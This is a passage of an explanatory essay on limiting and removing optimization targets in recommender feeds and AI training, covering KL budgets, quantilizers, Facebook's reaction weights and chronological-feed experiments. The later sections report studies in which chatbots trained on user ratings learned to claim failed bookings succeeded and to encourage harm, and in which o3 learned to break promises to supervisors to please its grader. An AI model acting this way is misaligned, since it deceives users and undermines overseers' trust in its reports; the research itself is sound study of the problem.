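Feed Z meets a cap of 2 exactly, but no value of λ makes it the best choice, because X scores highest when λ is below 1.2 and Y scores highest when it is above. The program therefore alternates between X and Y, choosing X about 40% of the time, for an average cost of 2 and an average of 6.4 minutes. This meets the cap, and the company does slightly better than with Z, but two sessions in five have a cost of 5. That may be acceptable if the cost is repetitive content, but posts about self-harm call for a limit on each session or each person, such as a legal cap on a minor's daily hours.

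In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) argue that fairness between groups of users or creators fits better as a penalty over a long period than as a hard rule at every step. Rules applied at a single moment can fail because the feedback between users and the recommender continues and brings the disparities back. This argument for averages is good for harms that build up slowly, but much weaker for a harm that can happen to one person in one evening.

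### YouTube's automated guardrails

YouTube looks for its prices before release and doesn't wait for violations. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a system called Automated Constraint Targeting, which keeps secondary metrics above set floors while the ranking pursues its primary objective. It solves

minimize ‖W‖² subject to S_i(W) ≥ ε_i for every secondary metric i

W is a list of extra weights, one for each secondary metric. S_i(W) is the level of metric i under those weights, and ε_i is its floor. W = 0 leaves the original ranking unchanged, so the system looks for the smallest change that satisfies every floor. If the original ranking already meets a floor, the weight for that metric is zero.

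To estimate S_i(W) without a live trial, YouTube shows two random videos from the candidate pool in prominent positions on a small fraction of requests and records what viewers do. For each setting in a grid of weights, the program then checks which video in each pair would score higher and averages the metric over those winners. It repeats the process regularly, for example daily, and separately for each experimental version of the ranking.

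In live tests, engineers altered the model in ways they knew would lower a secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a hand-set weight and by 2.25% with ACT. Routine retraining moves the metric by only about 0.8%, so ACT didn't quite keep it at its floor. This is probably because the estimates are imperfect. Across 100 past A/B tests, their correlation with the live changes was 0.82. On another metric, the shift shrank from 0.39% to 0.03%, but both shifts were upward, which is odd for a test of whether ACT can prevent a drop.

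ACT needs a version of each metric that applies to a single video, such as whether the viewer liked it, so it can't set a floor on how much users sleep. Chang and colleagues describe one of their two test metrics only as a video property and say the other governs how different formats are ranked. Their results are good evidence that a large service can hold a chosen metric nearly steady while conditions change, but they don't show whether that metric reflects anything users care about.

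### How heavily engagement may weigh

A company can also limit the weight on engagement relative to the other weights in its formula. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) worked out how large this relative weight may be in a model where recommendations change people's opinions.

Take one user and one topic. The user's opinion is x, with zero as the opinion the user would hold without the recommender, and the recommended content takes a stance u. Engagement is the product xu, which is large when strong content agrees with a strong opinion. At each moment the recommender's cost, which it tries to keep low over time, is

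−E·xu + S·x² + F·u²

where E is the weight on engagement, S combines the penalties on polarization and on moving the user away from the original opinion, and F penalizes strong recommendations. For a given opinion, the cheapest stance is u = Ex/(2F). Substituting it leaves

(S − E²/(4F))·x²

If the bracket is positive, the penalties for an extreme opinion outweigh the engagement it brings in, and the best policy leads to a stable state. The safe region is therefore S > E²/(4F). Because E is squared, doubling the weight on engagement requires four times the penalty.

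With E = 6, S = 9 and F = 1, the weights are exactly on the boundary and the cost equals (u − 3x)². A recommender whose stance u is always three times as strong as the user's opinion x therefore has a cost of zero. In a one-topic version of an example by Mariano and Frasca, the opinion changes at the rate u − 2x. Under this policy it grows at the rate x, so an opinion of 0.1 passes 1 after 2.3 units of time and keeps growing. Raising S to just 9.01 changes the best stance to about the user's own opinion, and the opinion then fades toward zero. Engineers who adjust the weights by trial and error would get no gradual warning near this boundary.

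A longer version, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), describes five kinds of failure outside the safe region. In one of them, no policy is best, because the recommender does better the more slowly it lets an opinion fade but far worse if it never lets the opinion fade. This version also adds a penalty on content far from the user's current opinion. In the one-user case, no penalty of this kind, however large, can repair a bad formula if S + F is no larger than E.

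All of this is theory, without data from users. Mariano and Frasca assume that the recommender observes every opinion, knows the social network and can recommend content of any strength, whereas a real feed runs out of extreme posts, so their thresholds can't be copied into a rule. But the condition shows that a rule has to limit the ratio between weights. If a law capped only the weight on engagement, a company could comply by dividing all its weights by ten, which would leave the order of posts unchanged.

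### Stopping early and staying near a reference

Another family of limits doesn't require anyone to measure the harm. It requires a reference system that behaves acceptably, and it restricts how far optimization may move away from it. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the reference π₀:

D = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

The sum runs over all possible actions a, such as the answers a chatbot could give. D is zero if the policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A developer can set an upper limit on D, subtract a multiple of D from the reward, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or stop training early.

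The reason for such limits is *overoptimization*: past some point, a higher proxy score goes with lower true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts and served as proxies. One way to optimize was best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. With s = √D, the gold score followed

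best-of-n: R = s(α − βs)

reinforcement learning: R = s(α − β log s)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at s = α/(2β). At twice that s, which means four times the divergence, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that the KL penalty worked only as a form of early stopping. The gold score at a given divergence was the same with and without the penalty, though this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, so a divergence limit that suits one method is wrong for the other.

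Later work found the same curve elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that pick among sampled answers.

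How large should the budget be? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie it to the amount of preference data. In their model the greatest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the divergence budget. Once K exceeds log M, more optimization cannot bring more true reward and may bring less. The budget should therefore grow very slowly: going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 justifies raising it by about 6%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. For the smallest proxy, log M without the root fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but they didn't train a model against the proxy.

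In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models on creative writing. A judge model picked the better of two stories by the model in training, and a larger gold judge rated progress on the Elo scale used in chess. One model's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a model whose judge had no special training for the task.

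Stopping at the peak would have avoided a 300-point drop, but the peak can't be identified from the proxy's own score. The developer needs a second measure that plays no part in training, and has to check it often. A more accurate judge doesn't replace that measure. Judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on a fixed test, yet in seven of eight matched settings they led to a lower peak than judges that answered at once. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. A single gold judge measured these peaks, and it agreed with readers' votes on human-written stories 79% of the time.

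### When a divergence budget fails

A divergence budget limits an average, which rare events barely affect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, as it is when X is heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy reward and a divergence close to zero. If V is light-tailed, these policies achieve almost no more true value than the reference model.

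A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy can behave exactly like the reference most of the time and occasionally give an answer whose error exceeds t. The table shows how far the policy must move from the reference to raise the average proxy reward by about 2 in this way. The last column shows the same distance for a light-tailed error that exceeds t with probability e^(−t).

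| Size of the error, t | Divergence needed, heavy tail | Divergence needed, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 nats | 1.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 nats | 2.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 nats | 2.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, a policy can achieve the same gain with less divergence from the reference by using answers with larger errors, so any divergence limit above zero still allows that gain. With the light tail, extreme answers are so rare under the reference that using them at all requires a large divergence, and a gain of 2 takes at least about 0.9 nats. If the error is light-tailed and also independent of the true value V, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit, provided that V has no upper bound.

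The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. Putting the best sequence in 1% of answers would take over 13 nats of KL divergence and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. But light tails alone don't make a proxy safe, since Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a reward model's errors aren't independent of true quality, because the answers it overrates most tend to be bad ones.

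One suggested protection is a bounded reward, which has no extreme values to exploit. But the bound can create a new error when the extremes are real. If a trading program is rewarded for profit, for instance, clipping that reward would make it ignore huge losses.

### Choosing at random from the top tenth

A stricter limit applies to every action separately. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a system with this limit, called a *quantilizer*, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as a safer alternative to maximizing. A quantilizer takes the actions that a trusted reference would choose, ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, a feed might draw posts as a human editor would, sort them by expected watch time and show a random one from the top tenth.

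No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference, so for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(a)c(a)

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a. Choosing from the top tenth raises the expected cost at most tenfold, even if nobody has ever measured the cost or thought of it. The worst case occurs when all of the reference's harm lies in that top tenth.

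A quantilizer limits rare disasters much more tightly than a divergence budget does. Suppose the reference does something disastrous one time in a million. A top-tenth quantilizer does it at most one time in 100,000. Its divergence from the reference is at most 2.3 nats, but a budget of 2.3 nats would also permit a policy that causes the disaster 10% of the time, because that policy needs only about 1.1 nats.

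This guarantee requires weak optimization, and it is only as good as the reference. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilization works when the proxy may overrate an action by any amount but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If overrating is limited and underrating is not, either copying the reference or plain maximizing has a better guarantee than quantilization.

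Carey also tried quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed proxies. The maximizer gamed the proxy in all three and did worse than the quantilizers. But quantilizing clearly beat copying human players in only one game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The programs learned from between 380 and 3,835 recorded games, and a small top fraction of those leaves little to learn from.

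Repetition also weakens the bound. If a system quantilizes each of three successive steps separately, a harmful sequence can become a thousand times as likely as it is under the reference.

### Faults common to all these limits

A multiplier penalizes only the harms that someone records, so the cliffhanger video from the four-post example would still get no penalty. Divergence budgets and quantilizers don't need that record, but they carry over whatever harm the reference does. If a teenager already loses half an hour of sleep to the reference feed, a tenfold bound permits a loss of five hours.

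A system optimizing under a cap that matters also ends up close to the cap, where measurement errors do the most damage. Suppose a service excludes posts with a harm score above 1, and the score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Of 1,000 posts with a true harm of 1.2, about 160 will score below 1 by chance. If harmful posts hold attention better, the ranking will place those 160 near the top, and the feed will be more harmful than the cap allows even though every post passed. A threshold of 0.8 would let through only about 23 of them, but it would also exclude more acceptable posts. The margin between the threshold and the cap has to grow with the pool of candidates, because a larger pool contains more posts that score too low by chance.

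Limits also tend to loosen. Managers who see a multiplier of 0.6 know that raising the cap from 2 to 3 would bring up to 0.6 more minutes per session, which is tempting for a team about to miss its goal. A limit can also loosen without anyone deciding to relax it. Suppose the floor is always set at the metric's level in the current version, and each new version falls 2.25% short of it, as in YouTube's test. After ten releases the metric is 20% lower, though no single release looks alarming. A divergence budget loosens in the same way if developers measure each round of training from the previous model instead of the original. To prevent this, a company can tie the floor and the reference model to one dated version and require a separate, recorded decision before anyone changes either.

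## Taking a target out of a ranking or training objective

A target usually appears in several places, so removing it takes more than one edit. A video service that wants to stop optimizing for watch time must do four things.

1. Set the weight to zero. This applies to the final ranking formula and also to the fast first stage that narrows down the pool. If the first stage still picks the 500 clips with the longest expected viewing, a formula without watch time can only reorder those 500.

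2. Stop using the signal as a training label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. While the model still predicts watch time, an engineer can bring the target back by changing one number. The company may keep recording watch time to see whether it creeps up, provided that the records don't feed the ranking.

3. Stop choosing releases by it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize a workshop with people from seven large platforms. They separate launch tests, which typically run for one or two weeks, from holdback tests, which compare users who received a team's new features with users who didn't, typically over 6 to 12 months. Companies use the holdback results as team goals, so a change to the launch test alone leaves that incentive in place.

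4. Name the replacement. If nobody does, the remaining weights take over in whatever proportions they happen to have. In the earlier example with X's weights, removing viewing time left the taunt in first place because replies still counted.

For a language model, the same steps apply to the reward, the ratings that train the reward model, and the choice of which saved version to release.

### How a removed target comes back

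A system can still select for a removed target through signals that correlate with it. Suppose watch time and likes are normally distributed across posts, with a correlation of 0.6. If a service shows the top 1% of posts by watch time, those posts average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in watch time. If it drops watch time and shows the top 1% by likes, those posts still average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in watch time (0.6 × 2.7), a reduction of only 40%.

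An engineer could remove watch time's remaining influence by subtracting the part of each post's likes that watch time predicts. But the service would still have to predict watch time, and it would lose whatever real value goes along with long viewing.

Release decisions can bring a target back even if no ranking signal correlates with it. Suppose a team builds ten variants of a feed that are equally good for users and differ in watch time only by chance. Releasing one at random leaves watch time unchanged on average. Releasing the one with the most watch time raises it by about 1.5 standard deviations, the expected maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.2% of watch time, the gain is about 0.3%, which few people would notice. After fifty such releases, watch time is about 17% higher if the gains compound, even though the ranking objective gave it zero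 weight throughout.

Noisy tests slow the rise in watch time but don't stop it. When the measurement error is as large as the real differences between variants, the gain is still about 1.1 standard deviations. Watch time also rises if a manager merely vetoes every variant that lowers it, since the remaining variants raise it by 0.8 standard deviations on average.

A company can also drop a target and replace it with one that rewards much the same thing. In 2018 Facebook changed its product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented this as giving up some of the time users spent on the platform to improve their well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, found that the company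 was also worried about a fall in comments and other interactions. The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment. It still measured engagement, and an argument under a post earned as many points as a friendly conversation. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

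Evidence on how users felt about the new ranking is mixed. Facebook's surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had become worse. A holdback test that year, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found 0.5% more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction under the new ranking. An experiment is normally better evidence than a trend in surveys, but this one could not measure the harm from publishers adapting to the new metric, because both groups were reading those publishers' posts.

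### The weight on the "angry" reaction

Facebook's handling of emoji reactions is the best-documented case of a company lowering a weight in steps and then removing it. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, recount the history using documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed. The weights below are multiples of the weight of a like.

| Date | "Angry" | "Love" |
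|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. That year staff proposed cutting the weight of several reactions, possibly to zero, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute because it didn't want to treat some emotions differently from others.

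Facebook also tried a limit, a mechanism from April 2019 that demoted posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions. Its effects are unknown, but demotions at Facebook generally did little to posts with very high scores. They could cut a bad post's score in half, which was enough for an average post with a score of a few hundred. Scores had no ceiling, though, and a few posts reached a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even when their scores were halved.

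After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Merrill and Oremus don't give the sizes of these effects. The company also made other changes at the time, such as no longer counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each, so the zero weight may not explain all of the reduction.

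The removal probably had little downside because the signal was small. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks came to about 2 billion points. This case supports removing a minor, counterproductive signal, but it offers little evidence about the downsides of removing a feed's main target.

### Predicted comments and shares on civic posts

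Facebook had begun a more ambitious removal a few months before the "angry" weight reached zero. Its formula ranked a post higher if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this "downstream" part for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020.

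Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other topics. She wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This was the same kind of veto as the manager's in the example above. The company had removed the target from part of the formula, but it didn't extend the removal because it still used the same target to decide what to launch.

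Removing a target only for certain topics also requires software that can recognize those topics. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for countries at risk of violence, noted that the civic classifier missed much of the relevant content in many of those countries. The planned one-month test therefore included removing the downstream share prediction for all content, which doesn't require classifying individual posts.

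In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was giving less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts (Stepanov and Gupta 2021, in *Political Content in Feeds*). The announcement understated the change. According to an internal document described in a 2023 Wall Street Journal article, which Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes at length, the company had removed that weight entirely. Usage fell, and the company accepted this. Stepanov and Gupta report that people in the tests said they saw less content they didn't find valuable. Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022.

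Public figures on the size of the benefit are scarce. According to *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023), removing some engagement incentives reduced bullying reports and views of misinformation and violent content in tests run by Meta, Facebook's parent company. Ravi Iyer worked on these problems at Meta.

In late 2021 Zuckerberg and Meta's board went further and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. This restriction on content worked much less well. Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality fell more than views of less trusted ones, and complaints about misinformation rose. Heavy demotion came at a "high and inefficient cost", according to an internal analysis reported by The Washington Times (2023), and by the summer of 2022 Meta had returned to the milder approach. The two measures overlapped, so it's hard to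 compare their effects. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers a period in which Facebook also stopped recommending civic groups and closed its News tab, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the weights.

Meta changed its policy again in January 2025. Its *Our Approach to Political Content* now describes treating political posts more like other content and ranking them by direct and indirect signals. No law had required the removal, so Meta was free to reconsider it.

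### Predicting users without being rewarded for changing them

Removing a target completely can discard a useful prediction. A recommender that ignores what people are likely to click will recommend poorly, but one that is rewarded for clicks can increase its reward by making people's tastes more predictable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to keep the prediction while removing the incentive to change people's tastes. A *path-specific objective* counts an action's effect on the reward, except for the part that passes through something the designer has marked as "delicate", such as the user's preferences.

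Let a be a series of recommendations, z(a) the preferences they produce, and r the resulting number of clicks. The two objectives are

ordinary: maximize r(a, z(a))

path-specific: maximize r(a, z(ā))

where ā is a default series, for example random recommendations. The system still chooses a, but it computes the reward as if the preferences had developed under ā.

Suppose a user clicks on 50% of cooking videos and 40% of political videos, and showing them one political video today raises the political rate to 90% tomorrow. With one video a day, two days of cooking bring 1.0 expected clicks and two days of politics bring 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so the ordinary recommender shows politics. The path-specific recommender scores both days with today's preferences, which gives politics only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so it shows cooking. If the user becomes interested in politics for some other reason, the path-specific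 recommender starts from the new preferences and shows more politics.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten types of users and ten types of articles, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific recommenders were about as accurate as ordinary ones and changed users' preferences less, but they still changed them, as did a recommender that chose articles at random. The method removes the incentive to influence people, so it protects them only if accidental influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove.

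A second difficulty is that nobody can observe how a user's preferences would have developed under the default. Experiments alone can't determine this over more than one step, so the designer has to rely on a model of the user or hold the preferences at their current values. The method also leaves the system free to exploit weaknesses a user already has. For example, the system can still score higher by showing cliffhangers to someone who already can't resist them.

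### Training on users' thumbs-up

AI assistants can exploit such weaknesses too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

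Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, which the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted such encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded these answers, it learned to identify those users from cues in the conversation and gave everyone else sensible advice.

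Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies that kept user ratings as the target. First, they mixed in examples from standard safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on benchmarks for flattery and toxicity, so a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have thought the remedy had worked. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings and learned instead to talk users out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

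The starting model had behaved well nearly everywhere, so in these settings leaving user ratings out would have been safer than filtering them. Experiments with simulated users can't measure how common the problem is in practice. But in a real case since then, OpenAI trained a 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up data and withdrew it because it flattered people.

Some AI developers rule out training on a model's written reasoning, so that it stays informative. But the harmful chatbots' written reasoning had played no part in training, and it still nearly always justified their answers by appealing to the user's well-being.

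### Learning to please the grader

A developer who drops user ratings still needs a grader, the process that scores a model's outputs during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training teaches a model to pursue the grader's approval itself. This is hard to tell from ordinary behavior, because a model that does what its developer wants and one that does what the grader rewards act alike whenever the developer and the grader agree.

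Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership had different preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capabilities, without safety training.

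| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, where the conflict was over harmless matters such as quotation mark style, the average shift toward the grader's preference also grew during training. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

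The individual percentages are less reliable than the gap between them. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its starting level, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The released o3 also had safety training, which these versions lacked.

The result means that removing a target may take more than deleting one criterion from the grader. If a model has learned to do whatever the grader rewards, it will adapt to the new grader and keep that general tendency. Penalizing bad behavior might then teach it only which behavior this grader penalizes, as Højmark and colleagues warn. The gap was smaller in the early version, which is a reason to restart from an early version when that is practical.

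### Choosing what goes in its place

A replacement can reflect what people value more closely than the old target and still deserve a smaller weight. In the model that Milli and colleagues use, the best weight for users is proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance

A behavior's weight should be proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by its variance. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the behavior is on the better of two items, and variance is the error in predicting the behavior. If survey answers are three times as faithful as likes, but the variance of their predictions is ten times as large because few people answer, they should get 0.3 times the weight of likes. When Milli and colleagues applied this method to about 70 million links shared on Facebook, the resulting weights also reduced misinformation, although the researchers had not targeted it.

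Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post, such as "Is this post worth your time?" In a 15-day test on political content in 2020, ranking by such predictions cut views of misinformation on Facebook by 12%. But the predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with real answers. By the arithmetic used above for likes, the top 1% of posts by predicted answer would be only about half a standard deviation above average in actual answers. The wording of the scale also matters. People mostly give a four or a five on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used one that runs up to "absolutely outstanding".

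A "show me less" button lets people state a preference deliberately, but few people use such controls. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Keeping a default setting is therefore weak evidence of what someone prefers. Rare signals can still be useful in ranking. Adding clicks on the small X in the corner of a post to a model of what people dislike reduced viral inflammatory content on Facebook by 8% to 10%. Organized groups can abuse these buttons to bury their opponents' posts, so some platforms limit how much the clicks count.

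**Quality ratings.** Paid raters, or models trained on their judgments, can score a post regardless of who is viewing it. Using these scores may appear to reduce engagement in a short test. Three weeks after YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5%, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Facebook removed quality terms from some users' ranking, and those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A two-week launch test would have been misleading in both cases. The weakness is that someone has to define quality, which is much easier for clickbait than for politics.

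**Long-term retention**, or whether people keep coming back, is harder to inflate with a misleading headline than clicks are, and it matters to the business. But return visits are a form of engagement, and people return to things they find hard to stop using. Cunningham and colleagues report strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention. A company that stops optimizing for watch time but chooses which changes to release by their effect on retention is therefore likely to drift back toward watch time. Retention is safer as a minimum requirement, to catch changes that drive people away.

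Platforms still need a measure for choosing releases. Surveys of users' overall well-being or satisfaction would come closest to what people want, but ranking changes typically move such broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 with the usual statistical standards takes about 6,300 respondents in each group, and an effect of 0.01 takes about 157,000. Only the largest platforms can survey that many people for routine releases. A smaller service would do better to ask about specific experiences, such as unwanted contact from strangers, which respond more clearly to product changes.

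## What happened when feeds stopped ranking by engagement

Researchers have tested three alternatives to ordinary engagement ranking, and public debate often treats them as one.

| Feed | What sets the order | Ban or limit |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | A rule that makes no predictions about the viewer, usually newest first | A ban, if the rule also ignores engagement |
| Personalization without engagement signals | What the viewer says they want to see | A ban |
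| Engagement ranking with harmful posts moved down | Predicted engagement, minus a penalty | A limit |

A feed can stop personalizing and still rank posts by engagement. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, removes both personalization and the engagement target, so a trial of one can't show which change made the difference. A chronological feed also turns off any limits the company had built into its ranking, such as demotions of misinformation.

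### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The largest test of chronological feeds took place during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) worked with Meta to randomly assign consenting users either their usual feed or a newest-first feed for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

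The chronological feed reduced the time participants spent on Facebook by about 21% and on Instagram by about 11%. Participants with the usual Facebook feed spent 73% more time there each day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. On Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%.

Guess and colleagues report that people saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party (affective polarization), didn't change significantly.

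Two other experiments from the same collaboration also left political attitudes unchanged. One reduced the number of reshared posts people saw, and the other reduced posts from like-minded sources (Niskanen Center, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*). In a *Nature* commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) concluded that the results show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarization.

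However, in a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and others pointed out that Meta's emergency measures around the election had reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed used for comparison. The trial may therefore exaggerate how much more untrustworthy content a chronological feed shows in a normal year.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Everyone in the 2020 trial had used the ranked feed beforehand. If ranking had influenced them, for example by leading them to follow certain accounts, three months without it might not reverse the effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could examine this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and 24% of their participants already used the chronological one.

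In the summer of 2023, researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main results cover 4,965 people. The table shows the effect of changing feeds, in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
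| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative, but switching it off didn't make them less conservative. Sample size is unlikely to explain this difference, because the group that started on the ranked feed was three times as large as the other.

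Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. Those who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. In a chronological feed, they would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched would. So the earlier ranking continues to influence a chronological feed through the accounts people follow.

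If this explanation is right, a trial that switches ranking off for existing users will underestimate what a ban could do for people who join later. A company that wanted to undo the influence of past ranking would also have to help users review the accounts they follow.

Another explanation for the asymmetry is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who kept the default. They were older, more educated and heavier users. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. The conservative direction of the effect is weak evidence about engagement ranking in general, since it may depend on X's audience and owner in 2023.

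### Asking users which tweets they want

These experiments measured what people did and believed, but not whether they wanted the posts the algorithm chose. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined that question. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 US Twitter users' engagement-ranked feeds, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Each user answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

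| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
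| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

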